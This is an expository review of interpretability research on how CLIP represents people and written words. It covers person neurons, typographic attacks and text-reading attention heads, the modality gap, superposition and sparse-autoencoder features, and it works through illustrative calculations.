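These rates are weak evidence about an average word, because the researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units that are sensitive to text, and "shark" by searching ImageNet class names for effective ones.

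The linear probe is more informative than matching pictures to typed captions, where the written word "pizza" could match the caption "pizza" by its letters alone, without any link to pictures of pizza. The probe doesn't use the text encoder and learned its classes only from pictures, so the written word "trash" must produce activations that the probe associates with pictures of waste containers.

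The activations could still come from separate units. Some waste containers have "trash" written on them, so a probe trained on such pictures could learn to use a unit that responds to those letters along with others that respond to the shape of a bin. "Meow" is harder to explain this way, since few photographs of Siamese cats include the word.

The responses of individual units give more direct evidence. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", although it also responds to necklaces. The finance neuron, unit 1330, responds to piggy banks and to "$$$". When dollar signs are written over an image of a dog, the model classifies it as a piggy bank, and OpenAI attributes this error to unit 1330. But the dollar signs also change the activations of other units. Switching off unit 1330 and repeating the test would show how much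 of the error depends on it.

Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP with people on the Stroop task, in which the word "green" might appear in red ink and the participant has to name the ink colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the colour conflict. CLIP takes the same time on every picture, but it made a very large number of errors. Shared units may contribute to these errors, since CLIP has a unit that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". However, CLIP chose among typed colour names, so it could also have matched the written word to a caption by its letters. Separate groups of units for colours and words could therefore produce the same errors.

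None of these tests involved people. An equivalent test for a person neuron would be to write "Donald Trump" on a photograph of someone else, then record how strongly the Trump neuron responds and which caption CLIP ranks highest. If CLIP ranked Trump's caption highest but the neuron hardly responded, the name would have had its effect through other units.

### Separating reading from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested a transformer version of CLIP without its text encoder. They gave the image encoder a photograph and pictures of written class names, then chose the name whose vector was most similar to the photograph's. The chosen name was correct for 15.58% of photographs in a dataset of 365 kinds of places and 10.58% in ImageNet, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% by chance. When the text encoder processed the names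 instead, accuracy was 37.25% and 56.72%. The image encoder therefore connects written words with what they describe, but much less reliably than the two encoders together.

CLIP can also read words that have no meaning. The researchers made pictures of 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters and had CLIP match each picture to the same string as typed text. It was right 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for real words. CLIP had probably never seen these strings, so it must have some ability to represent spelling that doesn't depend on knowing the word.

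Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to isolate this ability in CLIP's final vectors, which had 512 entries. They trained two matrices, each of which keeps only some directions in this space. Training for the first matrix brought pictures of words closer to the matching typed words and pushed photographs away from their class names, while training for the second did the reverse. They added a penalty that kept the chosen directions close to perpendicular, because without it the matrices distorted the space and performed worse.

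| Version of the final vector | Photographs classified correctly | Pictures of real words matched | Pictures of nonsense strings matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.72% | 76.27% | 61.88% |
| Trained to keep spelling | 0.19% | 91.89% | 88.15% |
| Trained to remove spelling | 50.37% | 1.39% | 0.09% |

Reading worked best with only 64 directions. Removing spelling also made CLIP more robust to typographic attacks, raising its accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about six percentage points, so the separation was not perfect.

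Materzyńska and colleagues worked with the encoder's output. Later studies looked for the parts of the network that add information about written text to that output. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the class token after every layer of several vision transformers, using photographs with a misleading word written on them. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

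The abrupt rise came after layers with attention heads that attend mainly to text. To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture fell on the words. They ranked the heads by this share and switched them off one at a time, leaving a head off if that reduced errors from misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a percentage point. This left 8 of 144 heads off in the smallest of five models and 26 of 576 in the largest. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points.

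When the researchers in the same study blurred the words in the pictures instead, accuracy rose by 19 to 33 points. If blurring removes nearly all of the words' influence, the selected heads account for 67% to 92% of it, depending on the model. The models could still read a little. The largest model's accuracy at picking the word in a picture from a short list fell by about 20 points, to 54%.

An attention head can attend to text without passing on its content. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore examined each head's output. They broke the output down into features with a method related to sparse autoencoders, then calculated how much of each feature's activation came from the part of the image containing text. Some heads had mostly text features, such as those for product labels and watermarks, and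 others had mostly object features. Many heads were in between, and the researchers assigned these to neither group.

Blocking the text heads raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 75.8% on the labelled objects that Materzyńska and colleagues had photographed, and lowered it by 0.4 points on ordinary pictures. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, they got almost the same ranking of heads (rank correlation 0.98 in a small model and 0.79 in a larger one), so their score finds heads that respond to script whether or not it is readable. In the small model, even a blank border gave a fairly similar result, so some of its "text" heads may simply respond to borders.

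At least some of the features in these heads distinguish between words. In a test with 100 words, 69% of the text features in one layer of the small model had the same word on at least five of the ten pictures that activated them most. This test does not show whether such a feature represents the word's letters or its meaning.

### What separate reading means for a person neuron

A network with separate parts for reading and seeing could still have one unit for a person's name and face, if the two parts stay separate through most of the network and feed into the same later unit. Suppose Anna's unit receives an input of 5 from units that respond to her face, or 5 from units that respond to her written name. Its activation is 5 in either case, so the next layer receives the same value from this unit whether the picture contained her face or her name.

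A unit for Anna may respond to both her written name and her photograph, but other units distinguish the two. Her written name also activates units for letters, and her photograph activates units for skin or hair. Removing the directions that represent letters from CLIP's output could therefore leave the contribution of Anna's unit intact. A good test would be to remove those directions and check whether a picture of her name still matches photographs of her. If it did, the name and the face would have more in common than spelling can explain.

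The same wiring could also combine unrelated things, as in the unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A response to both a name and a face is evidence for a shared unit, but calling what they share a concept requires more evidence, such as responses to other things connected with the person. The Trump neuron meets this standard better than would a unit that responded only to his face and his written surname.

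Separability does count against the stronger claim that reading a name and recognising a face are one ability applied to two kinds of input. CLIP can lose much of its ability to read and still classify objects almost as well as before. If the same is true of people, blocking the text heads should remove a person neuron's response to the name and leave its response to the face. Nobody appears to have tried this. One practical obstacle is that the known person neurons are in convolutional versions of CLIP, while these studies of attention heads used vision transformers.

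Hufe and colleagues also point out that their method only stops text from reaching the class token. The vectors for the picture's patches still contain information about the text, and multimodal language models often use those vectors. A unit that processes patches could therefore still respond to a written name even when CLIP's output hardly reflects it.

### The gap between pictures and captions

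The second sense of "multimodal", in which a typed name and a photograph get similar vectors, has a complication of its own. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors lie in completely separate regions of the shared space. They called this the modality gap and measured it by averaging the vectors of 5,000 pictures and of their captions:

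gap = ‖ (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ ‖,

where xᵢ is the vector of picture i, yᵢ is that of its caption, and all of them have length 1. The result was 0.82, a large distance for points that can be at most 2 apart.

CLIP can still match names with faces because it only needs the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones. Suppose each vector has three perpendicular parts. One depends on the person and contributes 0.24 to the squared length, one is the same for every picture and caption and contributes 0.60, and one contributes 0.16 but points in opposite directions for pictures and captions. The distance between the two averages is then 2 × √0.16 = 0.8, close to the real value. A photograph of Anna has these similarities:

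| Compared with | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's typed name | 0.24 + 0.60 − 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Ben's typed name | 0.60 − 0.16 | 0.44 |
| A photograph of Ben | 0.60 + 0.16 | 0.76 |

CLIP correctly matches Anna's photograph to her name rather than Ben's, but her photograph is still closer to a photograph of Ben than to her own name. This example assumes that image and text vectors represent a person in the same way, apart from a constant gap between them. That assumption has to be tested in the real model. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that only a few entries of the vectors drive the gap, which makes it more plausible that the other entries represent content similarly in images and text.

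Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues traced it to the start of training. An encoder with random weights gives all its inputs similar vectors, which form a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. This happens even if both process the same data, so the gap doesn't require a difference between pictures and language. They also moved CLIP's picture and caption vectors closer together after training and found that the contrastive loss rose, which suggests that minimizing the loss doesn't close the gap.

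*Two Effects, One Trigger* disputes the first part of this explanation, because a gap emerged even when training started without one. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) found that the contrastive loss creates a gap even between two encoders for the same kind of input. They closed it by adding terms to the loss that spread the vectors more evenly, and the resulting model classified pictures better. *Fill the Gap* (2025) still found separate regions for images and text in newer models such as LLM2CLIP, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that there is still no mechanistic explanation of how the gap arises.

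If the gap is mostly a by-product of the loss, it is weak evidence that CLIP has separate concepts of Anna for pictures and for captions. But the gap does mean that a high score between her name and her photograph is not evidence of a single shared representation, since that score only has to be higher than the scores for other names. The gap also affects attempts to break CLIP's vectors down into features, and some of those features are active only for pictures or only for captions.

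## How CLIP represents people who have no neuron of their own

Goh and colleagues write that the vast majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and that CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, which often have related meanings. In their example, the Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence, and that response is part of how CLIP represents him. They don't give a count to support "the vast majority", but published measurements of how many people CLIP can name allow a rough check.

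### How many people can CLIP name?

Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and had it pick the best-matching name from a list, with no extra training for the task. The table shows the share of photographs that two versions of CLIP named correctly. One is a large vision transformer, and the other is RN50x4, the model in which Goh and colleagues studied the Trump neuron.

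| Model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |

RN50x4 must have recognised as individuals most of the people it named correctly, because its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the list of possible names grew from 1,000 to 2,000. A name often indicates a person's gender and sometimes their ethnic origin, so CLIP could rule out many names without recognising anyone. But if it had only matched types of people to types of names, doubling the list would have given it about twice as many names of each type to choose from, and its accuracy would have roughly halved.

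RN50x4 correctly named the person in 37.3% of the photographs of 2,000 celebrities. If each celebrity had the same number of photographs, it must have named at least 746 of the celebrities correctly at least once. A separate unit for each of those 746 people would take up 29% of the 2,560 units in the last convolutional layer, and a random sample of 50 units would contain about 15 person neurons. That is hard to reconcile with the survey by Goh and colleagues, in which people are only one of 15 families of interpretable units, alongside others such as regions, emotions, art styles, holidays and brands. The layer has enough units for 746 people, so this argument also depends on most units having other uses.

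CLIP also recognises people who are much less famous. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for whether a model's training data included a particular person. The model chooses among 1,000 names for each of up to 30 photographs of the person, using 21 caption templates such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If it chooses the right name more often than any other with at least one template, the test counts the person as part of the training data.

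The researchers applied this test to three vision transformers trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned pictures. They used 144 people who each appeared in fewer than 300 of those pictures. Every model identified more than 69% of these people, and no model identified any of the eight people tested who were missing from the dataset. The largest model identified about 60% of the people who appeared in only 25 to 50 pictures.

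Eight people are too few to measure a false alarm rate, but nearly every celebrity the researchers checked was in the dataset. They therefore trained their own models, some with the RN50x4 design, on 2.8 million pictures whose captions had general words such as "actor" in place of names. They added named pictures of 100 people and left out 100 others. With 75 pictures per person, the models identified more than 95% of the added people and raised false alarms for fewer than 1.8% of the others. With ten pictures per person, they identified about two in three of the added people, and with a single picture, one of the models still identified 24.9%.

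A layer with 2,560 units could easily have a separate unit for each of 100 people, so the second experiment only shows how few pictures CLIP needs. The LAION results are more relevant to the counting argument, because the people who appear at least 25 times in 400 million pictures almost certainly far outnumber the units in one layer. However, the models in that experiment were transformers, which have a different structure from RN50x4.

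### Combining units with related meanings

A made-up example shows how CLIP could recognise Pence without a Pence neuron. Suppose a photograph of him activates the Trump neuron at 5, a unit for politicians at 8 and a unit for white hair at 6. A photograph of Trump activates the same three units at 30, 8 and 1. If the captions' text vectors have equal length, a caption's score is found by multiplying each activation by the caption's weight for that unit and adding the results.

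| Caption | Weights | Score for Pence's photograph | Score for Trump's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Pence | 0.2, 1, 1 | 1 + 8 + 6 = 15 | 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 |
| Another white-haired politician | 0, 1, 1 | 0 + 8 + 6 = 14 | 0 + 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Donald Trump | 1, 0.5, 0 | 5 + 4 + 0 = 9 | 30 + 4 + 0 = 34 |

CLIP chooses the right caption for both photographs. The Trump neuron supplies the one point that separates Pence from the other politician, so switching it off would leave their captions tied at 14. If CLIP really represents Pence this way, switching off the Trump neuron should make Pence harder to identify too.

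Goh and colleagues found combinations of this kind for emotions. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units, so they calculated the weights that captions such as "I feel bored" give to each unit and looked for small sets of units that distinguish the words. "Bored" combined the relaxed and grumpy units, and "surprised" combined celebration and shock. They removed some units by hand, which makes the combinations look simpler than they are. They did not publish similar combinations for people.

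A classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using only three units per category on average, had the correct category among its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many of the units served several related categories. Units for birds, for example, counted as evidence for bald eagles, kites and magpies. A few shared units can therefore carry a lot of information about a category, but they also leave out a lot, since a classifier that could use the whole layer guessed the right category first for about three in four pictures. Many combinations are available, as 2,560 units can form about 2.8 billion sets of three.

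Some concepts don't seem to break down into a few meaningful units. The best-known example is San Francisco, which CLIP can often recognise although OpenAI's researchers found no neuron for it. CLIP sometimes even recognised a neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks, in the researchers' own photographs. They also looked at the weights and found no simple combination of units for concepts like "California" and "city". They concluded that the activations must contain the information, either as a direction or in some more complex form.

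A direction here is a list of weights, one for each unit. In the simplified formula for CLIP's score, every caption defines such a list, so anything CLIP can match with a caption has at least an approximate direction in this layer. The number of units that contribute varies. For Trump, one unit probably contributes a great deal, whereas for San Francisco the weight seems to be spread over many units with no obvious connection to the city. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from personal photographs and an unsuccessful search, but it suggests that some people might also have only a direction and no neuron of their own.

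### More directions than units

A layer with 2,560 units has room for at most 2,560 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other. If directions only have to be almost perpendicular, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that neural networks exploit this to store more features than they have units, which is what they call superposition. The layer's activations are then a sum

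h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i in the picture and Wᵢ is its direction, with length 1. A later layer can measure how strongly Anna is present by taking the dot product of h with her direction. The result is her true strength plus interference from every other active feature, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and hers.

The cosine between two random directions in 2,560 dimensions is typically about 1/√2560 ≈ 0.02 in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The interference from ten other active features therefore partly cancels, and typically totals about √10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06. The measurement for Anna is about 1 ± 0.06 if she is in the picture with strength 1, and about 0 ± 0.06 if she is absent. If the layer also stores directions for 10,000 other people who are absent, the highest measurement among them will usually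 be only about 0.24. So in principle, a layer of this size can easily store a direction for everyone in CelebA.

Random directions are an idealisation, because units in CLIP's last convolutional layer can't have negative activations after the ReLU step. Interference therefore cancels less easily. Suppose each feature activates 50 randomly chosen units equally. The average cosine between two features is then 50/2,560, again about 0.02, but it is never negative, so ten features add about 0.2, compared with 0.06 for random directions. With only ten units per feature, ten features add about 0.04 on average, so a sparse code suits such a layer better.

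### Why it helps that most people are absent

Interference is small in these examples because few features are active at once. With 1,000 active features, the typical interference in the random example would be about 0.62, and the layer's activations would no longer reliably indicate whether Anna was present. But a photograph rarely shows more than a few of the thousands of people CLIP represents.

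Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect of this sparsity in small networks. Each network had to compress a list of features x into a smaller layer h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features counted more. The network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were never zero, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

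A network can represent two people in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. Suppose a picture of Anna gives h = 1 and a picture of Ben gives h = −1. The network measures Anna's presence as ReLU(h) and Ben's as ReLU(−h), so a picture of one of them alone gives 1 for that person and 0 for the other. If both are in the picture, h is 0 and the network detects neither. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, this happens in one picture in 10,000. If the network stored only Anna, it would miss Ben in one picture in 100.

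The ReLU step is essential because it removes the false measurement of −1 for the absent person. For a purely linear network, the loss is approximately

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls when the network represents a feature fully, and the second rises when features overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that in such a network, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays.

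People are a natural case for superposition because there are so many of them and each one comes up so rarely. Elhage and colleagues make this point about language models, which have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers. They guess that those names make up far less than one in a million of the tokens the models process.

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that superposition occurs in small networks with artificial features, but calls it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The idea that CLIP stores Pence or San Francisco this way is therefore a conjecture, and the paper's results don't match CLIP in every respect. In the small networks, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, which avoids confusion when both are present. In CLIP, Trump and Pence often occur together but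 share a unit. One reason may be that the small networks only had to reproduce each feature, so they gained nothing from treating related features alike. CLIP has to match images to captions, and captions about Trump and Pence have much in common.

### Why some features still line up with single units

If all directions were equally useful, person neurons would be very unlikely, because a random direction in a layer of 2,560 units has almost no chance of pointing along a single unit.

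In a layer without a nonlinear step, features need not line up with units, because rotating all the layer's directions and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights gives exactly the same output. A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose Anna's direction is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), so each has a unit. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A picture of both people then gives (0, 1.41). A picture of Ben alone, at twice the strength, gives (−1.41, 1.41), which ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41). The next layer therefore receives the same input for both pictures, whereas before the rotation it received different ones.

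Elhage and colleagues call the unit axes a "privileged basis" when something in the network's design makes them special in this way. They stress that this makes features more likely to align with units but doesn't guarantee it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) likewise says that the intuition needs further explanation and proposes one. With two units, ReLU moves every point where only one activation is positive onto that unit's axis. Units that are often active while the others are inactive might therefore be the easiest to interpret.

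*Contravariance Theory* (2026) compares networks that solve the same task. Their layers correspond weakly if a linear transformation plus a constant shift converts one network's activations into the other's, and strongly if the individual unit axes match. According to its theorem, if the task is hard enough and the networks correspond weakly in two successive layers, they must correspond strongly in the earlier one, because only matching axes put the bends of the ReLU functions in the same places. This explains why units might not be arbitrary, but it doesn't imply that any of them represents one person.

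Measurements also suggest that alignment is stronger in vision models than in language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the units of convolutional networks are much closer to the best possible alignment than the coordinates of a language model's residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. The residual stream's coordinates still show some alignment, even though no nonlinear function acts on them individually. ReLU and similar functions therefore can't fully explain the alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) predicts that such functions favour the unit axes but describes it as unclear whether trained networks develop local codes.

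None of this explains why CLIP has a unit for Trump but not for Pence. A possible clue comes from a version of Elhage and colleagues' small network with ten features, five hidden units and a ReLU in the hidden layer. When every feature was present at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features each kept their own unit, and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every unit represented several features.

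A larger network with 100 features and 40 units, which had to calculate absolute values, had both pure and mixed units when features were present 1% of the time. The units for the most important features tended to be pure. Many other units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so that feature accounted for nearly all of the unit's strongest activations but not for the weaker ones. The Trump neuron similarly responds most strongly to Trump and less strongly to other people, but those people are connected with Trump, whereas the features in the 100-feature network were related only by chance.

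People who appear more often in the training data should also be more likely to have their own neuron. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained small networks on 1,000 features and found that the networks represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all, and represented more frequent features better. However, this measures whether a feature has a direction, not whether that direction lines up with a single neuron.

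These results suggest a plausible explanation for why some famous people have their own neurons, although nobody has shown that CLIP's person neurons arose this way. A person who appears in many captions contributes more to the loss, so reducing interference with that person's direction lowers the loss more, and the ReLU makes aligning the direction with a single neuron a good way to do this. Distinctive things that often appear with the person may strengthen the effect. When two features always occurred together and a small network had room for only one, it stored their sum and ignored their difference. Trump's face, slogans and red hats often occur together, so a single neuron for all of them would save space and still help with captions. The same reasoning could apply to the cast of *Friends*. However, any one person is so rare in the data that the small-network results would usually predict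 a shared neuron.

### Units in CLIP that respond to unrelated things

If CLIP uses superposition, many of its units should respond to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues classified 18% of their sample as polysemantic in this sense, which would be about 460 units in the whole layer. These units don't prove superposition, because a unit could also respond to unrelated things in a network that stores no more features than it has units.

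Superposition alone doesn't explain why conjoined units, such as the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, combine things with similar spellings. Two features can share a unit with little interference if they seldom occur in the same picture, which is true of Philadelphia and the Philippines but also of Philadelphia and many things with dissimilar names. Goh and colleagues describe these units as a kind of midpoint between a unit that detects one shared visual detail and a unit with two independent meanings. This would fit their suggestion that such units are left over from early in training.

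The similarities between a polysemantic unit's meanings could also be coincidental, since each meaning takes many forms, any of which might resemble another meaning. To test this, researchers could randomly pair meanings from different polysemantic units and count how often the pairs look or sound as similar as the real ones. For a person called Philip, the unit that responds to both Philadelphia and the Philippines would provide some evidence of his name, but CLIP would need other units to rule out the city and the country.

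Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether mixed meanings lead to mistakes. They took pairs of categories, such as dogs and deer, and found the 100 units in a vision transformer that contributed most to choosing one over the other. From the words that described these units, they picked those that pushed CLIP towards "deer" and had a language model use those words in descriptions of dogs. An image generator then made pictures from the descriptions. The researchers discarded any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog.

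On average, CLIP classified 22.7 out of 100 of these dog pictures as deer. For four other pairs, such as ships and trucks, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. Descriptions based on 100 random units caused an average of at most 1.3 errors per 100 pictures for any pair. Words chosen for their similarity to the target in CLIP's shared space caused only 3.3 errors for deer and at most five for any pair, so ordinary connections between the chosen words and deer probably don't explain the result. The overlap between meanings therefore seems to affect CLIP's decisions, though usually not enough to change them.

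Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues looked for a similar effect using their pictures of coloured shapes. For each pair of features, such as red and square, they measured superposition across the 1,000 most selective units and compared it with how well CLIP's output separated the two features. Pairs with more superposition tended to lie closer together in the output and be easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak.

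A more basic problem is that their measure can't distinguish two pure units from two mixed ones. It adds up the two features' shares of each unit's strongest responses. If one unit responds only to red and another only to squares, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If both units respond equally to red and to squares, the total is (0.5 + 0.5) + (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 again. The researchers also recorded the outputs of each MLP's final linear layer, which join the residual stream without passing through a function that acts on each unit separately. Features are therefore less likely to line up with units there than in the MLP's hidden layer, so mixed units at that point are weak evidence about the rest of CLIP.

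### Could the mixed units be local after all?

A defender of local codes can object that these units look mixed only because researchers tested them with the wrong pictures. The objection is fair for the study by Gandelsman and colleagues, whose ImageNet pictures could make a celebrity's unit look like one for suits and limousines. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found no clear pattern in some units, and concede that the features that activate them most were probably rare or absent in their 500 pictures.

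The objection is less persuasive for the survey by Goh and colleagues. They could run millions of pictures from the same source as the training data through the model, whereas researchers who record from patients can't tell what a silent cell would respond to. If a person appears in one of every million pictures, a search of five million has a 99.3% chance of including at least one picture of that person. Goh and colleagues also used feature visualisation, which doesn't depend on a test set. The objection doesn't apply to the networks of Elhage and colleagues, who knew every feature and could see in the weights which units were mixed. But this only proves that training can produce mixed units.

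Even if the objection were right and every unclear unit in CLIP stood for one person, there might not be enough of them. Polysemantic and uninterpretable units made up 24% of the sample, which suggests about 614 in the whole layer, fewer than the 746 celebrities that RN50x4 must recognise from the CelebA dataset. However, some of the interpretable units are also person neurons, and the sample was small enough that the true number of unclear units could be as high as about 920. The comparison is therefore close on CelebA alone, but every additional person CLIP can recognise makes it less plausible that each has a separate unit. Units in earlier layers can't make up for a shortage, because whatever they detect has to pass through this layer to reach the output.

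A weaker version of the objection could still be true, in which a few very famous people have their own units and everyone else shares. That is close to what Goh and colleagues describe. Researchers could test how sharp the divide is by taking the names of several hundred people, calculating how much each unit contributes to the score of the right name over the wrong ones, and counting the units that account for most of the difference for each person. They might find one unit for Trump, a handful for Pence and hundreds for a minor actor, or they might find that even Trump's score depends on many units besides his own.

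## Features for David Beckham and Lionel Messi in sparse versions of CLIP

A minor actor whose identity CLIP spreads over hundreds of units may still have his own direction in the layer. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained CLIP itself to produce sparse outputs. They describe one output as an exclusive David Beckham feature and another as a dedicated Lionel Messi feature. These seem closer to grandmother cells than anything Goh and colleagues found in ordinary CLIP, so it matters how much of the result comes from the training method.

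### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes a list of activations x from the model and calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ a learned constant. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is another learned constant. Training reduces the average of

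‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which favours reconstructions with few active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise halve every activation, double the length of every dᵢ and get a lower penalty for the same reconstruction.

Suppose a layer has two units. A photograph of Ben gives the activations (5, 0), one of Clara gives (0, 5), and one of Anna gives (3, 4). Ben and Clara each have a unit, but Anna is spread over both. An SAE with three features could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the following encoder:

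| Feature | Weights | Constant | Ben's photograph | Clara's photograph | Anna's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1, −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clara | −2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Anna | 3, 4 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Anna now has one feature, and the decoder rebuilds her activations exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). An SAE with only the Ben and Clara features could also rebuild them, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. A separate feature for Anna lowers the penalty by 2λ on every photograph of her. Whether the SAE learns one depends on how often she appears and how many features the dictionary can hold.

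A weakness of the method is that a feature can stand for a common combination that the model never represents as one thing. In the example, if Anna did not exist but Ben and Clara often appeared together at strengths 3 and 4, the SAE would save just as much by adding a feature for the pair.

### People and places in Claude 3 Sonnet

This form of the SAE comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

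The features include many for famous people, such as Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These respond to descriptions of the person and to relevant history, but the published examples for them are all text. The evidence that features also respond to images comes from other subjects, notably the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature responds to images of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on activations from text, and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, much as the Trump neuron responds more weakly to Trump's associates.

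Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that for 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The sample was not specific to people, but it shows that a model can have a feature for a subject without having a neuron for it.

### What sparse autoencoders find in CLIP

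Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on a transformer version of CLIP and asked whether each feature has a single meaning. Their SAEs have no activity penalty and instead keep only about the 20 strongest features per picture. To score a feature, they rescale its activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They then average the similarity of all pairs of pictures, giving each pair a weight equal to the product of its two activations:

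MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ.

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations for pictures n and m, and sₙₘ is their similarity according to DINOv2, a separate image model. (The formula as printed divides by the number of pairs, but only a true weighted average can give scores near 1 to features that are active on few pictures.) A feature that responds only to close-ups of koalas scored about 0.9. In a study, 71 participants compared the top 16 pictures of two features, and their judgments of which set was more uniform matched the scores 79% of the time. The match was 93.5% when the scores differed by more than 0.8 and 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

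The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. This contrast probably overstates the advantage of SAEs. The original units have both negative and positive activations, so rescaling gives a picture with an activation near zero a value of about 0.5. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for ten photographs of Anna, −5 for one other picture and 0 for 989 more. Pairs of Anna's photographs then make up less than 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is roughly the similarity of two random pictures. An SAE feature with the same response to Anna and exact zeros elsewhere would get a score based only on her photographs, even though it would be no better at picking her out. Some units in these layers may therefore be selective at the top of their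 range despite the score of 0.01.

None of this involved individuals. Pach and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet, and their examples are features for koalas, pencils and knives.

An SAE on the image encoder alone also can't show whether a photograph and a typed name share a feature. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, therefore trained SAEs on the final vectors of both pictures and captions, in CLIP and three other models. For each feature, they calculated a modality score,

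average activation on pictures / (average on pictures + average on captions).

A feature that is equally active on pictures and captions scores 0.5. In all four models, almost all of the features responded nearly exclusively to one or the other. If features for people follow the same pattern, one feature responds to a person's face and another to their typed name.

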